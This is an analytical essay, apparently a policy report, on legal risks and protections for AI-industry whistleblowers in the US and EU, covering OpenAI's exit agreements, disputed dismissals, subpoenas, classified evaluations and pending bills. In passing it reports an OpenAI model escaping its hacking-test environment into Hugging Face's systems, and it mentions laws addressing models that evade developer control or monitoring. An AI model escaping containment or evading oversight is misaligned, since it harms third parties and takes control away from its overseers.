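- **A trade-secret claim.** American law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue, and prosecutors can charge theft, which carries up to ten years in prison.
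- **Dismissal.** Almost everywhere in the United States, an employer can fire someone at any time for nearly any lawful reason. No court has to agree that there was a leak.

Prosecutors used trade-secret laws against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about AI chips to a personal account while working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding was not a whistleblower, and the ordinary theft offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which a person warning the public normally lacks. A civil lawsuit does not require that intent, and a failed safety test could count as a trade secret because competitors would want to know about it. There is no public record of an AI company suing a safety critic on this basis, but the legal risk to employees is hard to assess.

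### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign (reproduced in Willison, 2024). It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

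The ban on mentioning the agreement did separate harm by keeping outsiders from knowing whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they were under contract. If ten former safety researchers say nothing bad about a company, an outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will reasonably take some comfort from that.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him admitting that the provision "should never have been something we had in any documents". He said he had not known about it. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents containing such terms, and that OpenAI had given some people a week to decide. The signature does not prove that he lied, because an executive can sign a long legal document without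 taking in every clause, but employees with a week to decide faced the same terms whether or not he knew about them.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that "most" left room for exceptions, and that anyone still bound by the agreement would be unable to say so. Piper, who was in a good position to know, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely, but the secrecy of the original agreement makes it hard to rule out that some people remained bound.

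Employees also risked being unable to sell their units, even if OpenAI didn't cancel them. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could normally turn their units into cash only when it organised a sale, and its terms let it decide who could take part. Employees who were excluded could be left with units they couldn't use to cover expenses such as a mortgage.

### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

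Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle highly capable AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, risking equity that press reports valued at nearly $2 million, most of what his family owned. OpenAI changed its policy a few weeks later and let him keep the equity, but he did not know that would happen when he refused. His refusal shows that the agreement did not silence everyone, but it is no guide to how many people were silenced, since most would probably have signed.

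On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several of them withheld their names. Three of the best-known computer scientists in the field, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). It asked AI companies to accept four principles, which Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* also covers:

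1. Do not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

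A company could adopt the first three without giving up any secrets. The fourth is harder to accept, because an employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and an alarmed but mistaken employee could publish information that nobody can retract. To address this objection, the signatories agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous route once a company has a proper one. The employee and the company could still disagree about what was necessary.

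Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little the group had alleged. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. They might, but a critic with no evidence could give the same excuse. Broad secrecy also hurts the companies, since they cannot easily refute a charge that nobody is free to describe in detail.

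### Dismissals with disputed causes

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He had worked on its team for controlling AI systems more capable than humans. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive, which he said was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

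Aschenbrenner believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was a memo he had written the year before. In it, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research. After a security incident, he gave the memo to some board members, and he says he received a formal warning for doing so. He also says the company told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagrees with many of his later claims about its work.

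Nobody disputes that he shared a document with outsiders, so OpenAI could cite a rule, as it did when it fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang in 2026. But if his colleagues regularly sent out similar documents for comment, as he says, OpenAI enforced the rule selectively. It could have answered that charge by showing how it treated other employees who did the same. His complaint was also odd for a supposed leaker, because he wanted the company to guard its secrets more closely.

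Sayidali and colleagues cite OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 as a case where retaliation is almost impossible to prove. Ryan Beiermeister, vice president of product policy, had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* reports that OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence for alleged discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*, OpenAI says its decision had nothing to do with any issue she raised.

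In a leak case, outsiders can at least ask whether the leaked material was sensitive. But the accusation against Beiermeister is unrelated to adult mode, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep the evidence private because a colleague made the complaint. She may have been right about the product and still have treated him badly. Or the managers who acted on the complaint may have sincerely believed it even though it was wrong, which would make their action unjust but not retaliatory. The public record does not show which of these explanations is correct.

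### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

OpenAI has also put legal pressure on people it never employed. In an American civil lawsuit, each side's lawyers can send outsiders a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge first. The recipient can object, and a court can then narrow or cancel the demand, but a small organisation has to find a lawyer whether it objects or complies.

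In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the plan or supported AI regulation, according to Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

One of them was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In August a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena on Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill, which was still before the legislature. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published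 a long report on OpenAI. He said the company in effect wanted the names of everyone he had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors. Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and, Kwon said, had not fully disclosed its funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure. Kwon added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only asked for it to fit with other standards. The company had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin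 replies that this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

Encode said Musk did not fund it, and it refused to hand over any documents. By October 2025 it had heard nothing more. Johnston said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk was paying him.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief that supported some of his arguments. But a question about funding would have been enough. Messages about a state transparency bill had little to do with a lawsuit over the company's structure, and a list of journalists' names would mainly be useful for finding out who was talking to the press. The breadth of the demands is the best evidence of intimidation, but it isn't conclusive, because litigators routinely ask for more than they expect to get.

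A judge can restrain such demands. That same August, a magistrate judge in the Musk case blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling did not concern the nonprofits. OpenAI later won the case at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), and there is no public sign that it needed Encode's documents to win.

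Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the company publicly under his own name. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by writing it.

### The Espionage Act

Under the Espionage Act of 1917, anyone who wilfully gives information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to it can be imprisoned for up to ten years per offence. Courts generally require proof that the government kept the information secret and that its release could do damage. The Act predates the modern classification system, so prosecutors do not strictly have to prove that a document was classified, but a "secret" stamp is strong evidence for them.

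A defendant cannot argue that the disclosure served the public interest, because the offence depends on what they knew and did, not on why they did it. The jury doesn't have to decide whether the government was hiding wrongdoing, so judges tend to exclude evidence of it as irrelevant.

Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter secret documents about American drone strikes. According to the documents, nearly nine in ten people killed during one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. Prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence about Hale's motives. He pleaded guilty in March 2021 and could explain himself only at sentencing, when a judge may consider motive. Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 45 months in prison and told him that he could have been a whistleblower without taking any of the documents.

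O'Grady was right that Hale could have condemned the strikes without breaking the law, as other veterans did. But without the documents, the figure would have been one analyst's word against the military's. Hale had the same problem as the AI tester, but he also faced prison for disclosing his evidence.

There is a serious argument against allowing a public-interest defence. If good intentions were enough, anyone with a clearance could overrule the government about what to keep secret, and a jury would consider the damage only after it had happened. One possible compromise is Canada's secrecy law, which includes a narrow public-interest defence that normally requires people to try official channels first.

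### What classification would change for AI

There is no public record of an Espionage Act charge over a warning about AI safety. A private company's own research normally falls outside the classification system, which covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. AI findings can be classified when the government does the testing or pays for the work.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes this more likely. It requires several agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

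Suppose an engineer's own tests show that a new model can break into hospital networks, and her company intends to release it anyway. If she tells a reporter, the company can fire and sue her, and she can respond in civil court, perhaps with the help of a whistleblower law. Now suppose that government testers made the discovery instead, and she learned of it in a classified briefing. If she tells the reporter, she risks losing her clearance and being criminally prosecuted, and she can't defend herself by showing that the warning was true or that the company ignored it.

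In practice she might have both kinds of knowledge. If she had run her own test a week before the briefing, her result would not be classified, but she could struggle to prove that she was describing her test and not the briefing. A cautious lawyer would tell her to keep quiet about both.

The order does not force companies to take part, and it explicitly rules out a compulsory licence for new models. It also makes sense to classify some results, since a list of the systems that each model can break into would be very useful to an attacker. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that few people would object to its cybersecurity measures on their own. But when a result about a dangerous product is classified, the people who use the product cannot see it.

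### The halt on published evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, already tested AI models and published some of the results. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but, in the remarks quoted, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The order itself contains no such instruction.

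Later evidence mostly supports the report. Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible", but he relied on the same article. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessment reports, although the center kept testing models. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

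The halt was not complete. On 17 July the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model. In late November this was still the only news item on the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page uses the center's new name and still describes it as responsible for leading "unclassified evaluations". Officials were evidently willing to publish the weaknesses of a Chinese product, but this does not show whether they would publish an embarrassing result about an American one.

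The administration has also removed or withheld information about AI testing. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed from its website the details of agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two had reached in September. The White House had also removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began to lead CAISI in April. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If they are right, he lost the job partly because of where he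 had worked rather than anything he had said.

None of this shows that officials buried a particular finding. Some of the Journal's sources described a struggle over which agency would control testing. A government may also sensibly pause publication while it decides what is safe to release, but five months is a long pause. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

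Critics could cite reports by CAISI's staff, who are not critics themselves, without revealing anything confidential. Without those reports, the public depends more on company disclosures, Britain's equivalent institute, and leaks, so a government that worries about leaks has some reason to keep publishing the reports.

### Describing a danger without giving it away

Some AI secrets need protection. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. NIST notes in its GLM-5.2 assessment that people who run a model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, and a thief can do the same. Working instructions for attacking a hospital network or making a virus more dangerous are harmful in almost anyone's hands. A company would be right to fire an employee for posting model weights or instructions like these, whatever the employee's motives.

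A warning rarely needs to include such material. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment states that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards do. The summary does not include the attacks or the questions. It might show an attacker which model to try, which is a real drawback, but the model was already available to download and its users needed to know about its safeguards.

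An employee could divide what she knows in the same way:

| What she can disclose | What she should leave out |
|---|---|
| The model can break into a widely used type of software | The flaw, the attack code and the prompts |
| It helped non-experts past an obstacle to making a biological weapon | The organism, the obstacle and the instructions |
| The company protects its weights badly | The location of the weak point |
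| Managers released the model against the safety team's advice | Training methods and unrelated product plans |

The left-hand column is enough for a legislator to start asking questions, but it is easy to deny because she has left out the proof. The usual solution is to prepare one version for the public and another for someone who is allowed to check the details. Five Democratic senators used this approach in August 2026 when they asked the administration how it decides to limit access to advanced AI models. They requested "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

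This works only if the person who sees the details is independent of the company and has the power to act on them. It also doesn't help an employee whose contract treats even the summary as confidential. A company could fix that by excluding descriptions of serious risks from its definition of confidential information but still protecting weights, attack code and dangerous instructions.

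## What whistleblower laws protect

The United States has dozens of separate whistleblower laws instead of a general one, and most protect private employees only if they report that someone broke the law. These laws work better for fraud than for AI, because a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law, as the Right to Warn signatories complained in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues give a more recent example. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected the job of an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

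A more suitable standard already covers federal employees, who may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. New York is one of the few states that give private employees similar protection. Federal judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, but a general fear that AI will one day escape human control probably wouldn't qualify.

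### How an employee proves retaliation

An employee who sues over a dismissal normally has to prove why the employer acted, although the employer holds most of the evidence. California's SB 53, the federal laws for contractors' staff and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) all make this easier by dividing the question into two steps:

1. The employee shows it is more likely than not that their report was a contributing factor in the punishment. It need not be the main reason.
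2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him over his security memo, but OpenAI disputes his account. If a court believed him and the memo counted as a protected disclosure, he would pass the first step. OpenAI would then have to prove convincingly that it would have fired him for sharing a brainstorming document with outsiders even if he had never written the memo. The memo probably did not qualify under any law in force in 2024, because weak security is not in itself illegal.

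### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law in force that protects AI employees specifically. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that their company has violated the law, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that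 the harm must also come about in one of the ways the law lists, which include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

A covered employee can take a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A company may not use a contract to prevent these reports. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees, and a judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

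SB 53 has no special route for disclosing classified information, and a state could not authorise its release. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so an employer could argue that the law doesn't cover a danger in a military project.

Critics of California's AI law object most to how few employees it protects. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have no protection, while a colleague on the safety team who reports the same thing does. Contractors and outside testers do not count as covered employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. Because the company assigns responsibilities, it also has some influence over who is protected.

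California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to the government or a manager, so "illusion" is too strong a word. Warnings about dangers that break no law are protected only if the employee has the right kind of job and the danger is very large. A warning about the Hugging Face break-in might not have met the second condition, since a break-in at one company does not obviously threaten 50 lives or a billion dollars.

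### Employees of government contractors

Two older federal laws protect some AI employees more broadly, although Congress did not write them for AI. Both protect employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies to Department of Defense and NASA contracts and grants, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 applies to those of most other agencies.

These employees may report gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law related to the contract. They may also report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The laws don't clearly require the danger to come from the contract work. Someone who builds a consumer chatbot at a company with a Pentagon contract could therefore try to claim protection under them, though a court might well reject the claim.

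The recipients include a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and the officials who oversee the contract. Law enforcement agencies, courts, and managers or other employees responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct also count, but journalists do not.

An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who investigates. The head of the agency can then order the contractor to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, other damages and legal fees. If the agency refuses, or does nothing for 210 days, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The two-step test of proof applies at every stage.

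These laws have large security exceptions. They do not cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities, or about matters a contractor's employee discovered while working for such an agency. An engineer who tests models for the National Security Agency has to use separate, narrower intelligence whistleblower rules, and the agency's role in the June 2026 executive order may put more AI staff in that position. Neither law gives anyone a right to disclose classified information.

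President Trump may also have made contractors more nervous about Congress. He directed them to notify the White House of congressional requests for information on their work and to cooperate with the White House in responding, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A presidential directive cannot repeal a statute, so an employee who goes to a member of Congress on her own initiative is still protected. But an employer could easily cite the directive to staff as a reason not to talk.

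### When an official orders the reprisal

Under current laws, a contractor generally cannot excuse a reprisal against a whistleblower by saying that a federal official asked for it. The exception is when the official had the authority to order the reprisal and gave the contractor no choice. A Pentagon manager whose contract lets him remove people from a project might use this exception to get rid of a tester who had embarrassed him.

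S. 874, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, would close the gap. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), no executive branch official would have the authority to ask a contractor to carry out a reprisal, and an agency could propose disciplinary action against an official who did. The Senate passed the bill on 29 April 2026 without objection. Its sponsor, Senator Gary Peters, said that loopholes had let officials "retaliate against whistleblowers with absolutely no accountability". A House committee had unanimously approved a companion bill, but S. 874 still needs House approval and the president's signature to become law.

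The bill would also delete the exclusion for intelligence work and protect people who refuse an order that would require them to break a law related to a contract. It would stop employers from forcing claims into private arbitration. Under the present laws, employees cannot waive their "rights and remedies", but in 2020 a federal appeals court sent one case to arbitration because the statute did not guarantee a particular forum. The bill would add the word "forum" and explicitly mention arbitration agreements.

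S. 874 protects contractors and subcontractors as well as their staff. A small firm that evaluates models could perhaps use this protection if a larger contractor dropped it for reporting a danger. The protection would probably have done little for Anthropic, because the government itself punished the company, and the company was refusing uses that the Pentagon considered lawful.

### Immunity for trade secrets

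An employee who keeps her job may still fear a lawsuit for revealing a trade secret. Since 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) has given individuals civil and criminal immunity under federal and state trade-secret laws when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal.

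The immunity covers anyone, including contractors and outside researchers, but only if they suspect a violation of law, so it does not help with a danger that is legal. It also doesn't stop an employer from firing the person, who then needs one of the other statutes. Courts have generally treated the immunity as a defence that the person has to prove, so it may not end a lawsuit early. It doesn't excuse breaking into a system to obtain the evidence, or affect the laws that protect classified information.

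Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that restrict the use of confidential information. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's contract can still sue, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

### The European rules since August 2026

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects far more people than any of the American laws, but only when they report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

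The directive covers employees, self-employed workers, contractors' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and job applicants, provided they learned of the breach through work. It also protects people who help them, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may report a breach that has happened or is very likely to. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch think deadlines like these are important because the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nobody will act.

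A whistleblower may also go to the press if, for example, the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. In a lawsuit, the employee only has to show that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify its decision. National courts can award compensation and temporary relief. The directive also blocks claims for disclosing trade secrets if the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

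The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People can send encrypted, anonymous reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. For roughly the first eight months, the directive did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers only lawbreaking, but European employees can report some of the most worrying AI risks that American whistleblower laws miss, because European companies have more rules to follow. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A company that ignored evidence that such a model evades monitoring might well be in breach.

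The directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An employee in the United States can send the AI Office a tip about a model sold in Europe, but European employment law probably won't stop her American employer from firing her. The American trade-secret immunity doesn't cover her tip either, because it protects disclosures to officials only if they are federal, state or local officials in the United States. Her best protection would be to stay anonymous.

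### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or S. 1792, would give AI employees across the United States the kind of whistleblower protection that SB 53 gives a few of them in California, and it would cover reports of less serious dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

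The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a security vulnerability that could let a foreign state or someone else steal AI technology, such as a model's weights
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

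Under the draft law, staff could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to investigate. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says that reports to the media or watchdog groups would not be protected. The draft appears to have no special route for classified information, so staff with clearances would still have to follow the secrecy rules.

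An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could then go to federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The usual deadline would be six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee discovers the relevant facts, whichever is later, with a limit of ten years. Contracts could not remove these rights, and employers could not require arbitration.

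Bullock and Arnold thought the bill met nearly all the criteria they had set for such a law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also support it but list many gaps. One is how the bill's double back pay would apply to equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts have not settled how back pay treats equity that an employee has yet to earn. If a court counted only cash, doubling it would roughly replace what an engineer had lost, with little or no added penalty for the employer.

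Another gap is that the bill doesn't mention visas, although an engineer on an H-1B visa may have to leave the country long before her case ends. Ganz and Koch suggest letting whistleblowers with a plausible case stay temporarily.

Outside evaluators may lose the most from how the bill defines who is covered. AI developers often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes without payment. A tester may discover that the developer reported only the flattering results. But she works for the testing organisation, so on a plain reading the bill would not protect her against the developer. Gitau and colleagues want to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

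Congress has made this mistake before. A 2002 law protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department read the law so narrowly that it dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covers contractors' staff. Correcting the definition before the bill passes would be easier than amending the law later.

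### Where the bill stands in Congress

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the chair of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent before senators left for a recess. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, a report on another bill, explains that this procedure avoids a long debate but that a single senator can block it. Grassley's attempt failed. The bill, S. 1792, was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which does not mention who, if anyone, objected.

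In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extends protection to contractors, but a month earlier, all three said in an analysis with Gitau that S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both houses. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. S. 1792 has backers in both parties, so a Democratic Congress could revive it.

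Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It also includes whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues rate S. 1792 as the strongest proposal and call the draft a step forward only "to an extent". They credit the proposals generally with a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and limits on arbitration.

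Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills, and its safety rules are now in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this bill would require safety plans, incident reports and outside verification, but does not mention whistleblowers. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

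The package could reduce protection. The original draft would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, and Trahan's office said it would replace California's frontier safety law, SB 53, with federal rules. If Congress did that without enacting strong whistleblower terms, covered employees could lose the special protection SB 53 gives them. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive, because the draft leaves some general state laws in place, but that law does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

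### Objections to the wording

Gitau and colleagues say the words "failure to appropriately respond" in S. 1792 have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could claim that almost any step it had taken, such as setting up a working group, was appropriate.

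Read literally, the wording might also fail to protect an employee who promptly tells her manager about a danger, which is what most companies ask employees to do. She would not yet be reporting a failure to respond, because the company would have had no chance to respond. A judge would probably try to avoid that result, but the employee can't count on it.

Gitau and colleagues are right that Congress should delete the phrase, since the ordinary danger standard already excludes trivial complaints. One defense of the phrase is that it gives the company a chance to fix a problem before it becomes a federal matter. Congress could do this better through the list of recipients, for example by requiring an internal report first except in an emergency.

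Employers' most serious concern is about secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take valuable technology to a competitor without consequences. They think S. 1792 avoids this by protecting only reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials. That seems right for deliberate theft, but secrets could still leak by accident, because a congressional office may protect technical files less well than an AI company does.

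The other worry is weak claims. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could send her manager a safety warning and later say that it contributed to her dismissal. Since the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence in its defense, it may prefer to settle. Gitau and colleagues would favor employees further by presuming retaliation whenever the employer acts within 90 days of a report. California already has a similar presumption for some claims. Such a presumption helps genuine whistleblowers, who rarely have direct proof of their manager's motive, but it would also make a last-minute warning more tempting for someone about to be fired. A company that keeps honest records of poor performance should usually be able to defend itself.

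Ganz and Koch cite research finding that whistleblowers uncovered 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. This supports protecting whistleblowers in general. But investigators can check a fraud claim against financial records, while a prediction that an AI model will behave dangerously is harder to verify, so a larger share of honest AI warnings may turn out to be wrong. The laws allow for this by requiring only that the whistleblower's belief be reasonable, even if it proves incorrect.

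Whistleblower groups also disagree about whether the law should protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to protect it when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that proposal, advise against it in their own guide because it would be "unprecedented in the US". It would be new for private AI employees, but the law already protects federal employees who reveal a danger publicly, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model may therefore have more freedom to tell a journalist than the engineer who built the model.

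### One finding and four reports

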